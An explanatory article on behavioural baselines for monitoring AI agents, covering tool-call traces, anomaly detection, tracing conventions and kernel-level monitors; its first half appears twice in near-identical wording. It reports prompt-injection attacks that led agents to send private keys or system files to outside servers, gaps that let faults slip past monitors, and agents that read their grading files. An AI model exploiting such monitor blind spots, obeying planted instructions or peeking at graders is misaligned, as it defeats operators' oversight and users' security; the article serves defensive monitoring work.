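# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: comparing expected and observed actions with observability tools

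## What is a behavioural baseline for an AI agent?

A behavioural baseline for an AI agent is a model of what its operators expect the agent to do. They compare the baseline with records of what the agent did and examine the differences. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers have modelled the normal behaviour of users and programs since the 1980s. It has spread to AI agents as companies give them access to customer records, payment systems and email.

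Here, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool call is one request by the agent to a program, database or service. It has a name, arguments (the details the agent fills in, such as an order number) and a result. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of anomaly detection for agents, defines the agent as a function π, with aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T). At step t, the function takes the history hₜ of earlier actions and their results, the goal G and the set T of available tools, and returns the next action aₜ. Because the history includes earlier results, an unexpected database result at step two can change every action from step three onwards.

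A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the request to the end, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Researchers differ on how much a trace holds. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) includes only the final reply and the tool calls, with their names and arguments. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes a fuller record that mixes structured metadata (which model ran, which step belongs to which) with free text such as the user's question and the model's messages. Many comparisons need only the trajectory, which is the ordered list of tool calls.

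### The refund agent

In this invented example, an online shop uses a refund agent with four tools: L looks up an order, P checks the refund policy, R issues a refund and M sends the customer a message. The shop has kept the traces of 100 past runs.

| Past runs | Tool calls in order | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | L P R M | Look up the order, check the policy, refund, tell the customer |
| 30 | L P M | Look up the order, check the policy, tell the customer, no refund |
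| 10 | P L R M | Check the policy first, then look up the order, refund, tell the customer |

Now a new run comes in: L R M. The agent has paid out a refund without checking the policy.

To catch this, the shop needs a record of what the agent did, a model of what it expected, and a rule for deciding when a difference between them matters. The traces are the record, and the model could be as plain as the table above. The rule could flag any sequence the agent has never produced before, which would catch L R M and let all three older patterns through. With the same record and model, the shop could instead flag any sequence that makes up less than 15 per cent of past runs. That would also catch L R M, but P L R M falls below the threshold, so if the agent goes on as before, staff would also have to check one ordinary run in ten.

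A deviation is a measured difference between a run and the baseline, and it may or may not be a fault. Yagubyan's similarity measure for tool sequences shows that a deviation's size can be a poor guide to which it is. The measure counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Compared with the shop's most common sequence, L P R M, the new run L R M lacks one call and scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The refusal L P M also lacks one call and scores 0.75, while P L R M needs two edits and scores 0.5. The run that skipped the policy check therefore scores the same as the thirty refusals and higher than the ten runs that only made the calls in a different order. The score leaves out which call was missing, which is what matters to the shop here.

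### Two meanings of "expected"

A behavioural baseline for an AI agent can describe either what the agent should do or what it usually does. The first is like a railway timetable, and the second is like a regular commuter's knowledge of when the train usually arrives.

A specified baseline is written in advance, as reference trajectories, rules or declared limits. For the refund agent, it could be a single rule that every R must have a P somewhere before it. The new run breaks that rule, while all 100 past runs satisfy it, including the thirty that contain no refund. The specification may also come from the agent. The monitoring platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) compares the tools in an agent's stated plan with the tools it called, and lists the unplanned and missing ones. If the refund agent had planned L, P, R and M, the platform would report P as missing. If the agent had left P out of its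 plan, the platform would report no discrepancy, which is the weakness of letting the agent write its own specification.

The actions a specification leaves out also affect which faults it can detect. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on making agent behaviour observable, reports that comparisons with reference tool calls often ignore calls that only read data, because reading leaves the system unchanged. L and P are both reads. Without them, the correct run L P R M and the faulty run both become R M, so the comparison can't distinguish them.

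A learned baseline is estimated from past runs. Liu and colleagues argue for this kind because writing a full set of rules takes a lot of manual work and still lets some bad runs through. The shop above may never have thought to write down "check the policy before refunding", but a sequence that appears in none of 100 past runs still stands out.

However, a learned baseline contains whatever the agent used to do, good or bad. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinic's triage agent, which reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a department. The agent has often made a certain series of calls that ends with the ear, nose and throat department. That series would be right for a patient with a sore throat but wrong for one with foot pain. Liu and colleagues therefore call a run normal only if its order of calls matches patterns seen before and its content also makes sense for the task.

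Rare behaviour can also be correct. Only ten of the shop's runs checked the policy before looking up the order, but all ten checked it before paying, which is all the rule requires.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often an agent's regular behaviour is also correct. He gave an agent 200 questions from HotpotQA, a test set whose questions need facts from more than one text, and ran each question ten times with each of four language models. When the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82 to 87 per cent of the answers were right, depending on the model. When they followed four or more, accuracy fell to between 41 and 65 per cent. Regular behaviour is therefore decent evidence of correct behaviour. But on 5.5 to 10 per cent of the questions, the agent followed only one or two sequences and its most frequent answer was wrong, because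 an early wrong step led it down the same bad path each time. Some of these answers were marked wrong by mistake. Among the hardest questions, about 30 per cent of the regular-but-wrong cases were right answers in slightly different words. The runs that varied most, which a monitor would treat as suspect, were right about half the time.

Learned baselines are worth having alongside specified ones because they can flag problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. The refund example shows that the same alarm can mean either that a run broke a rule or that no past run looked like it. The second leaves the reviewer with more work to do.

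### Where the idea comes from

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Denning (1987) hypothesised that break-ins and other misuse of a computer show up as abnormal patterns in its audit records, the logs of who used what. Her model uses metrics and statistical models to profile how subjects, such as users, behave towards objects, such as files. It also has rules for learning from new audit records and for detecting anomalies. Many later systems could build on the design because it assumes no particular computer system or type of attack.

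Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of users. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A long program can produce an enormous number of complete call sequences, so a full run is unlikely to match an earlier one, but the order of calls over short stretches was far more regular. Their method slides a small window along the trace of a normal run and stores in a database which calls follow each call, and how many places later. It then slides the window along a new trace and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

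Their main test was sendmail, a mail program with several known security holes. They composed 112 messages to cover as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six, a database of about 1,500 entries covered them all. Three successful attacks produced mismatch rates between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent. Normal mail produced no mismatches, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had built the database by adding every mismatch from normal mail. They left testing on a working mail server with real users for later study.

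Two points from that paper apply directly to agents. A baseline can be either specified or learned. Other researchers had written formal specifications of the operations that a privileged program may perform, but Forrest and colleagues preferred to collect examples of normal runs, because nobody then has to work out the specification from the code. They also acknowledged that their method would miss an attack that uses a normal set of system calls, or an intruder who logs in with somebody else's account. The method also ignored the arguments of the calls.

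Commercial security products later adopted the same approach under the name user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits the research firm Gartner with coining the term in 2015 to cover servers, routers and other devices as well as users. Gartner's *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) describes comparing a user's or device's behaviour with its own past behaviour and with that of its peers. For example, an accounts clerk who downloads the customer database at midnight is departing from both her own usual behaviour and that of the other clerks.

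### What is different about agents

Forrest and colleagues expected regular behaviour because the code of most programs is static and system calls sit at fixed places in it. An agent's tools also have fixed code, but a language model chooses which one to call next, usually with some randomness. The same request can therefore lead to different valid sequences of tool calls.

Yagubyan measured how much repeated runs of the same task differ. He ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models released in 2024 and 2025, for 1,140 traces. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. On the similarity measure described above, averaged over all pairs of runs of the same task, the tool sequences scored 0.87, where 1 would mean that all ten were identical. The arguments were less consistent, at 0.69. On vague requests such as "Help me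 prepare for my meetings tomorrow", for which several strategies are reasonable, the sequence score was 0.79 and the argument score 0.52.

In his data, variation in the sequence was associated with failure. Tasks with a similarity of at least 0.90 had 90.2 per cent correct runs, against 61.2 per cent for the rest. Variation in the arguments was not associated with failure, and he calls it benign. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, which make up much of the variation he saw. I would not assume the same for payments, where an agent can make the right four calls in the right order and still refund ten times the price.

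## What is a behavioural baseline for an AI agent?

A behavioural baseline for an AI agent is a model of what the agent's operators expect it to do. They compare the baseline with stored records of what the agent did and examine cases where the two differ. The practice comes from computer security, where researchers have modelled the normal behaviour of users and programs since the 1980s. It has spread to AI agents as companies give them access to customer records, payment systems and email.

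An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool call is a request to a program, database or service, and it has a name, arguments (the details the agent fills in, such as an order number) and a result. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), a study of anomaly detection for agents, represents the agent as a function π, with aₜ = π(hₜ, G, T). Here aₜ is the action the agent takes at step t, hₜ is the history of earlier actions and their results, G is the goal and T is the set of available tools. Because each action depends on earlier results, an unexpected database result at step two can change everything the agent does from step three onwards.

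A run is one execution of the agent on one task, from the request to the end, and a trace is the stored record of a run. Researchers differ on what a trace includes. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, counts only the tool calls, with their names and arguments, and the final reply. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, describe a fuller record that mixes structured metadata (which model ran, which step belongs to which) with free text such as the user's question and the model's messages. Many comparisons need only the trajectory, which is the ordered list of tool calls.

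### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop has a refund agent with four tools: L looks up an order, P checks the refund policy, R issues a refund and M sends the customer a message. The shop has kept the traces of 100 past runs.

| Past runs | Tool calls in order | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | L P R M | Look up the order, check the policy, refund, tell the customer |
| 30 | L P M | Look up the order, check the policy, tell the customer, no refund |
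| 10 | P L R M | Check the policy first, then look up the order, refund, tell the customer |

Now a new run comes in: L R M. The agent has paid out a refund without checking the policy.

To catch this, the shop needs a record of what the agent did, a model of what the shop expected, and a rule for deciding when a difference between them matters. The traces are the record, and the model could be as simple as the table above. Even with the same record and model, the choice of rule greatly affects how many runs staff have to check. If the shop flags any sequence the agent has never produced before, it catches L R M and lets all three older patterns through. If it flags any sequence that makes up less than 15 per cent of past runs, it also catches L R M, but P L R M falls below that threshold too, so staff will also have to check one in ten ordinary runs if the agent goes on as before.

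A deviation is a measured difference between a run and the baseline, and it may or may not be a fault. Yagubyan's similarity measure for tool sequences, for example, can give a faulty run and an acceptable one the same score. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. Compared with the shop's most common sequence, L P R M, the new run L R M, which skipped the policy check, lacks one call and scores 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The refusal L P M also lacks one call, so it gets the same score. P L R M needs two edits and scores 0.5. The run that skipped the policy check therefore scores the same as the thirty refusals and higher than the ten runs that only changed the order of the calls. The score doesn't show which call was missing, which is what the shop cares about here.

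### Two meanings of "expected"

A behavioural baseline for an AI agent can describe what the agent should do or what it usually does. The first kind is like a railway timetable, and the second is like a regular commuter's knowledge of when the train usually arrives.

A specified baseline is one that someone writes in advance, as reference trajectories, rules or declared limits. For the refund agent, it could be a single rule that every R must have a P before it. The new run breaks that rule, while all 100 past runs satisfy it, including the thirty that contain no refund. The specification may also come from the agent. The monitoring platform in *BekchiAI* (2026) compares the tools an agent planned to use with the tools it called, and lists the unplanned and missing ones. If the refund agent had planned L, P, R and M, the platform would list P as missing. The weakness of letting the agent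 write its own specification is that the platform would have nothing to list if the agent had left P out of the plan.

What a specification leaves out also matters. According to *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on making agent behaviour observable, comparisons with reference tool calls often ignore calls that only read data, since reading leaves the system unchanged. L and P are both reads. If they are ignored, the correct run L P R M and the faulty run both become R M, and the comparison misses the fault.

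A learned baseline is estimated from past runs. Liu and colleagues argue for this kind because writing a full set of rules takes a great deal of manual work and still lets some bad runs through. Even if the shop never wrote down the rule "check the policy before refunding", a run that skips the check stands out if its sequence of actions never appeared in 100 past runs.

A learned baseline contains whatever the agent used to do, good or bad, and a familiar sequence can be wrong for the case at hand. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinic's triage agent, which reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a department. The agent repeats a series of calls it has made before and recommends the ear, nose and throat department, which would be right for a patient with a sore throat but is wrong for one with foot pain. They therefore call a run normal only if its order of calls matches patterns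 seen before and its content makes sense for the task.

Rare behaviour can also be correct. Only ten of the shop's runs checked the policy before looking up the order, but all ten complied with the rule because they checked the policy before paying.

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, measured how often an agent's behaviour is regular but wrong, or irregular but right. Mehta took 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one text, and ran each question ten times with each of four language models, for 8,000 runs in all. When the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, the answers were right 82 to 87 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When they followed four or more, accuracy fell to between 41 and 65 per cent. Regular behaviour is therefore decent evidence of correct behaviour. But on 5.5 to 10 per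 cent of the questions, the agent kept to one or two sequences and its most frequent answer was still wrong. Mehta attributes this to early wrong steps that commit the agent to a bad path, though some of these answers were only marked wrong because of their wording. Among the hardest questions, about 30 per cent of the regular-but-wrong cases were right answers in slightly different words. The irregular runs, which a monitor would treat as suspect, were right roughly half the time.

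Learned baselines are more than a stopgap for specified ones, because a rule can catch only what somebody has already thought of. But the two support different claims. A broken rule is nearly enough to conclude that a run went wrong, while a reviewer who knows only that a run was unlike any past run still has most of the work to do.

### Where the idea comes from

*An Intrusion-Detection Model* (Denning, 1987) hypothesises that break-ins and other misuse of a computer show up as abnormal patterns in its audit records, the logs of who used what. The design uses metrics and statistical models to profile how subjects (such as users) behave towards objects (such as files), and it has rules for learning from new audit records and detecting anomalies. It therefore includes the record, the model and the decision rule. Many later systems built on it because it assumes no particular computer system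 or type of attack.

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, applied the idea to programs instead of users. They recorded system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A program of any size can produce an enormous number of complete call sequences, so any given run is likely to be new, but they found that the order of calls over short stretches was far more regular. Their method slides a small window along the trace of a normal run and records in a database which calls follow each call one place later, two places later and so on. It then does the same for a new trace and counts the pairs that are missing from the database. In their example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

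Their main test was sendmail, a mail program with several known security holes. They composed 112 messages to exercise as many normal variations as possible, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six, all of that behaviour fitted into a database of about 1,500 entries. Three successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatch rates between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent. Normal mail produced no mismatches, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they had built the database by adding every mismatch that normal mail produced. They left testing on a working mail server with real users for later study.

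Researchers were already choosing between specifying and learning a baseline then. Some had written formal specifications of the operations that a privileged program may perform. Forrest and colleagues preferred to collect examples of normal runs, because this avoided having to work out a specification from the code. They acknowledged that their method would miss an attack that uses a normal set of system calls, and would probably miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's account. The method also ignored the arguments of the calls.

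Commercial security products adopted the same approach under the name user and entity behaviour analytics, or UEBA. IBM's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* credits the research firm Gartner with coining the term in 2015 for products that extend the analysis of users to servers, routers and other devices. Gartner's *Market Guide for UEBA* (2018) describes profiles built across time and peer groups. For example, if an accounts clerk downloads the customer database at midnight, her behaviour differs from both her own in past months and that of the other clerks.

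### What is different about agents

Forrest and colleagues could expect regular behaviour because the code of most programs is static and system calls sit at fixed places in it. An agent's tools may also have fixed code, but a language model chooses which tool to call next, usually with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different valid sequences of tool calls.

Yagubyan measured how much runs of the same task differ by running 19 tasks ten times on each of six models released in 2024 and 2025, for 1,140 traces. The tools were simulations that always return the same output for the same input, so any variation had to come from the model. On the similarity measure described above, averaged over all pairs of runs of the same task, the tool sequences scored 0.87, where 1 would mean that all ten were identical. The arguments were less consistent, at 0.69. For vague requests such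 as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", which allow several reasonable strategies, the scores fell to 0.79 for sequences and 0.52 for arguments.

Combinations of model and task with more varied sequences failed more often. Those with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90 had 90.2 per cent correct runs, against 61.2 per cent for the others. Variation in the arguments was not linked to failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That is plausible for search phrases and date formats, which account for much of the argument variation in these tasks, but it is a poor guide to payments, where an agent can make the right four calls in the right order and still refund ten times the price.

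Mehta's runs varied too, averaging 2.3 to 4.2 distinct sequences per ten runs of the same question, depending on the model. Such counts exaggerate the variation, however. *GraphACM* (2026), a paper on measuring the consistency of agents, criticises them for treating two sequences as different even if one just has an extra action. A refund agent that looks up the same order twice (L L P R M) would count as doing something new, and the shop's first rule would flag it.

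A baseline for an agent therefore has to include a set of acceptable sequences. The share of each sequence depends on the customers as much as on the agent. If more customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, the share of L P M will rise above 30 per cent even if the agent works the same way.

Some of the signals that UEBA products use for people are also much less informative for agents. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Exabeam, argues that activity at 3 am is no warning by itself, because agents may legitimately work around the clock, and that one ordinary workflow can involve dozens of services within seconds. It also claims that most organisations have little understanding of what is normal for their agents. Simon Hunt, chief product officer of Securonix, another vendor, still considers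 unusual operating times and a jump in the amount of data retrieved worth a look. Both companies sell this kind of monitoring, and neither article offers measurements. They may disagree less than they seem to, because hours and volume that mean little against a human working day can be informative against the agent's own history, as when a job that has run at six every morning starts at noon. Even then, Hunt adds, the cause may be misuse, a compromised agent, configuration drift or a legitimate change in how people use the agent.

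Engineers also use "baseline" to mean aggregate metrics, which are less detailed than a set of sequences. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises teams to collect metrics for each agent over two to four weeks, such as how often it selects each tool or escalates a case, and to keep updating them as normal behaviour changes. It recommends sending behavioural anomalies to a human reviewer and immediately escalating those with security implications. Averages like these are better for detecting slow shifts than single unusual runs. For example, adding the run L R M to the refund agent's record lowers the share of runs with a policy check only from 100 per cent to 99.

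### How to score a detector

A monitor can flag a good run or let a bad one pass. Researchers use five measures to describe how often it does either:

- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.
- Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that the monitor flags.
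- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a random bad run a higher score than a random good one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Mehta's experiment provides real values for these measures. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the detector flagged an answer if the ten runs followed more than four different sequences. Precision was 72.1 per cent, recall was 54.4 per cent and the AUROC was 0.775. The precision and recall are consistent with 43 flagged questions, 31 of them among the 57 that the model got wrong. F1 would then be 0.62, and the 12 false alarms among the 143 correctly answered questions would give a false positive rate of about 8 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best detector, which measured how widely the answers varied, had a precision of only 23.9 per cent and an AUROC of 0.619. A flag added little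 information, because 18.5 per cent of all that model's answers were wrong.

Even these figures probably overstate the detector's performance, because Mehta reports whichever measure worked best for each model. The detector also needs ten runs of the same question. The refund shop cannot refund a customer ten times to check whether its agent acts consistently, so its baseline has to come from what the agent did for other customers.

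## What does an agent's trace record, and what does it leave out?

The refund shop can compare runs only on what its traces contain. Tracing tools usually store a run as a tree of spans, which are timed steps such as model calls or tool calls. Each span has an identifier, the identifier of its parent (the step that started it) and attributes, which are named values such as the tool's name. The invented trace below is of the run L R M, in which the agent paid a refund without checking the policy.

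| Span | Parent | Step | Start | Length | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Agent | 0.0 s | 6.1 s | Name: refund-agent |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | 0.0 s | 1.2 s | 900 tokens in, 30 out |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call L | 1.2 s | 0.2 s | Argument: order 7731. Result: £40, delivered |
| 4 | 1 | Model call | 1.4 s | 1.5 s | 1,010 tokens in, 35 out |
| 5 | 1 | Tool call R | 2.9 s | 0.6 s | Arguments: order 7731, £40. Result: paid |
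| 6 | 1 | Model call | 3.5 s | 1.4 s | 1,090 tokens in, 60 out |
| 7 | 1 | Tool call M | 4.9 s | 0.3 s | Argument: the message. Result: sent |
| 8 | 1 | Model call | 5.2 s | 0.9 s | 1,190 tokens in, 20 out |

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. All eight spans share a trace identifier, which marks them as one run, and a conversation or session identifier, which links the run to the customer's other requests.

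The shop gets the trajectory by selecting the tool spans and sorting them by start time, which gives L, R, M. If a second agent is involved, the shop also needs the parent identifiers to tell the agents' calls apart. For example, if the refund agent had handed the payment to a payments agent, R's parent would be the payments agent's span, and sorting only by time would mix the two agents' calls into one sequence.

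### The names a baseline depends on

OpenTelemetry is an open-source framework for producing, collecting and exporting traces and other records of running software. Its semantic conventions are agreed attribute names that let people compare traces from different tools. According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the project's generative AI group formed in April 2024, began with model calls, and later added agents and tools. OpenInference is a separate set of conventions for AI applications. It builds on OpenTelemetry's spans, and the Phoenix platform uses it.

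| What a baseline needs | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
|---|---|---|
| Type of step | `gen_ai.operation.name`, e.g. `execute_tool` | Span kind, e.g. `TOOL` |
| Tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `tool.name` |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | `tool_call.function.arguments` |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | `output.value` |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name` | `agent.name` |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `session.id` |

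The two sets use "span kind" differently. As Arize's *OpenInference Span Kinds* explains, OpenTelemetry's kinds, such as `CLIENT` and `SERVER`, describe network calls, while OpenInference's describe the type of AI operation. According to OpenInference's specification, every OpenInference trace is still valid in OpenTelemetry's transport format, so one database can store both. But a query for `gen_ai.tool.name` finds nothing in a trace that uses `tool.name`, and a baseline built on that query would show the refund agent calling no tools.

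Some names are also easy to misread. In Arize's list of attributes, `tool.parameters` holds the definition of a tool's parameters, such as whether one is a whole number. A baseline that used it for arguments would show that the refund tool takes an amount, but not what the amount was. Agents can also call tools on other servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Greptime's example gives such a call the operation name `execute_tool` but a span name that begins with `tools/call`, so a search for spans named `execute_tool` would miss it. The server can add its own span for the same call, and a shop that counted both would record L twice.

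The names aren't final. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is marked "Development". The project set up a separate repository for these conventions in mid-2026, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on an old page, directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the repository still had no official release on 21 August 2026.

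Changes in the conventions can look like changes in the agent. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 required a tool span's name to include the tool's name. Existing tracing libraries keep using the version 1.36 format unless a developer opts in to the newer one. If the shop identifies steps by span name, a library update could make every run look new.

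### What the application doesn't report

Spans come from code inside the application, so they contain only what someone set it up to report. Many tracing libraries leave out the text of prompts and replies by default, and the conventions allow tool arguments and results only where privacy policy permits. This is reasonable, since a refund trace may contain a customer's address and complaint. But without the arguments, a £40 refund looks the same as a £400 one. For sensitive data in production, the conventions recommend storing the full text elsewhere, under its own access rules, and linking to it from the span.

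Sampling removes whole runs. If the shop keeps a random tenth of its traces to save storage, it has a nine in ten chance of missing the run L R M.

Broken links between systems can make a good run look bad. Greptime describes how an agent and an MCP server can produce two unconnected traces of the same work. Suppose the refund agent had asked a separate policy agent to do the check, and that agent's spans had ended up in another trace. The shop would see L R M and raise an alarm, although the check took place. Both systems can prevent this by passing on the same trace identifier, but only if both support it.

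A trace also doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason for an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes information that influenced a decision from information that supports it. In the refund trace, the result of L, "£40, delivered", probably influenced the payment, but it doesn't justify a refund. The model's stated reasoning might help, but *AgentSpy* notes that some providers return it encrypted. The survey also found little reporting of traces protected against later tampering.

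The largest gap in a trace is what a tool does after the agent calls it. *AgentSpy* gives the example of an agent that uses a file of instructions to check citations. An attacker adds an instruction to run a script. The agent's log shows one command that finished successfully, but the operating system's log shows a subprocess opening the user's private login key and then connecting to an outside server.

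### Recording from outside the agent

Monitors at the operating-system level record the system calls of running programs, without relying on the agent or its tools to report anything. Forrest and colleagues used the same kind of data in 1996.

*AgentSpy* runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. It then reduces each run to the commands run, files opened and hosts contacted. The tests covered three models and 77 tasks. In 92.2 per cent of comparisons, runs of the same task were more similar to each other than runs in a set that included another task. A baseline could therefore use these records even though agents vary from run to run.

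The records also showed behaviour that outcome tests had missed. For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two researchers inspected the records and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them. In six of those 16, the agent had read the files that would be used to grade it.

A separate test used tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the agent's guidance. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 50 runs, and fixed rules caught 14 of these with no false alarms in the other 32. In the four missed runs, a script added an attacker's address to a project's settings, inside the folder where the agent was allowed to write. No rule covered that, so even with a complete record, detecting attacks requires a good model of what is acceptable. The monitoring caused no significant slowdown, but ten runs per condition were enough to detect only large effects.

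Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, also record the agent's conversation with its model. Their monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads messages to and from the model at the point where the encryption software handles them in plain form, and it records the processes, files and connections of the agent and its descendants. It then links a model's reply to later actions by three signals:

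- the process descends from the agent;
- the action follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds;
- a filename, web address or command from the reply reappears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether it looks suspicious. In one of three case studies, a hidden instruction on a web page made a coding agent send a system file to an outside server. The monitor condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the run a high attack score. Zheng and colleagues report no detection or false positive rates. The monitor slowed three coding tasks by 0.4, 3.4 and 4.9 per cent, with three runs per condition.

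In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the system-level record adds. For each of 4,047 sessions, they captured the application's record (the available tools, the user's request and the agent's transcript) and the system calls. They trained or prompted ten detectors on each record alone and on both together. The table shows the average AUROC for four of the twelve types of attack.

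| Attack | Application record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying data out through a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Corrupting the audit log | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |
| Planting false references in retrieved text | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The application record was close to useless for detecting the attack that copied credentials to a log, because it showed neither the read nor the write. The false references changed only text, so they left no distinctive system calls. Adding system calls to the application record improved detection of all twelve attack types, although some of the gains were tiny. The measured benefit may be inflated, because King and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the recorded evidence showed its effect, and the detectors used the same evidence.

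System-level baselines can also learn the behaviour of the software around the agent. When King and colleagues applied one detector to a different agent program, its AUROC fell to 0.662. They traced the fall to a count of temporary files. The original program wrote these files in every session, but the new one wrote none in 57 per cent of sessions.

### Joining the two records

System calls show that a process opened a file, but not which request led to it. If two refund agents run on one server, the shop needs to know which one made a suspicious connection. Wong and Chen (2026) argue in *ExecWeave* that matching events by time alone is unsafe when several things happen at once, and that blaming the wrong agent can be worse than admitting that the source is unknown.

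Their system keeps the two records separate and adds a link only when one process fits. For a command s that the agent reported, let K(s) be the set of observed processes that match it within a window of at most three seconds. The link φ(s) is then

φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise,

where r is a process and ⊥ means no link. If two processes fit, the system leaves the question open. It also labels every such link as an inference and not as proof of cause.

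The rule links a command to the wrong process when the monitor misses the real one and detects one similar process. Wong and Chen confirmed this in a constructed test. The error could happen in practice with their portable version, which takes snapshots at intervals and can miss short-lived processes. With snapshots every 20 milliseconds, it caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds. With snapshots every 500 milliseconds, it caught none of the 16-millisecond processes and only 13 of 30 that lasted about 260 milliseconds.

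The portable version increased running time by 62.3 per cent on the longest of three workloads and 408.8 per cent on the shortest. These figures can't be compared with AgentSight's much lower ones, because Wong and Chen timed programs that only handled files and started processes, whereas Zheng and colleagues timed a coding agent, which also spends time waiting for its model. The shortest workload took 0.09 seconds without monitoring and 0.47 seconds with it, so a fixed start-up delay may explain much of its percentage increase.

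### Which signals show where a failure began?

A trace can show that an agent failed without showing which step caused the failure. Zhu and Pu (2026) tested this in *TelemetrySuffBench* by removing information from traces and asking five language models to diagnose the failures from what was left.

The study tested models on 312 generated traces of simulated workflows that update a ticket, a document or an order. Of these traces, 216 contain a planted fault, in which one of nine components picks a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, and a final check reports the mismatch. The models had to decide whether a fault had occurred and, if so, at which step it began.

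With the full trace, every model detected faults with an F1 of at least 99.3 per cent, and the models named the right step in 33.8 to 97.2 per cent of faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then cut the traces down to the fields that map directly onto the general OpenTelemetry or OpenInference conventions. Detection stayed at 99.5 per cent or above, but no model named the right step more than 0.5 per cent of the time. About 99 per cent of the answers pointed to the later step where the damage became visible.

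Other OpenTelemetry traces may still be useful for diagnosis, since both reduced versions used the same cautious selection of fields and a team can record more. The detection scores are also high largely because the reduced traces still show when the final check fails. The refund run L R M has no such check and ends with "sent".

In a second experiment, on 216 of the traces, Zhu and Pu sorted the information into seven groups and removed one at a time. These are the results for six of the groups:

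| Removed from the trace | Right step named, range across five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3–100% |
| The decision: which reference the component chose | 0% |
| Provenance: which record each reference leads to | 9.0–66.0% |
| Links between steps | 56.2–100% |
| Tool inputs, results and changes of state | 81.2–100% |
| The expected and actual values in the final check | 39.6–99.3% |
| Success or failure status | 41.0–100% |

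The seventh group, identity, covers who acted and with which tool. It mattered most in combination with other groups. A trace with only identity, decision, provenance and the final check's values still gave 86.1 to 100 per cent accuracy. Without identity, accuracy fell to between 5.6 and 61.8 per cent. A trace with only tool activity, the check's values and the status gave zero for every model. Four of the five models were at least as accurate when tool activity was removed from the full trace, perhaps because later detail had drawn them away from the origin.

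The score of zero when decisions were removed is partly a result of the design. Each fault was paired with another that began at a different step, and the two traces were identical without the decision, so guessing between them would be right only about half the time. The models did worse than that because they nearly always chose the step that followed the reference. In a small trial with a second type of fault, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly named the right step in 92 per cent of 25 faulty runs with full traces and in none without the decision.

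Real failures, where no fault was planted, are harder to diagnose. In 218 public traces of such failures, the five models found the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of cases when given the full content, and in none of them without it.

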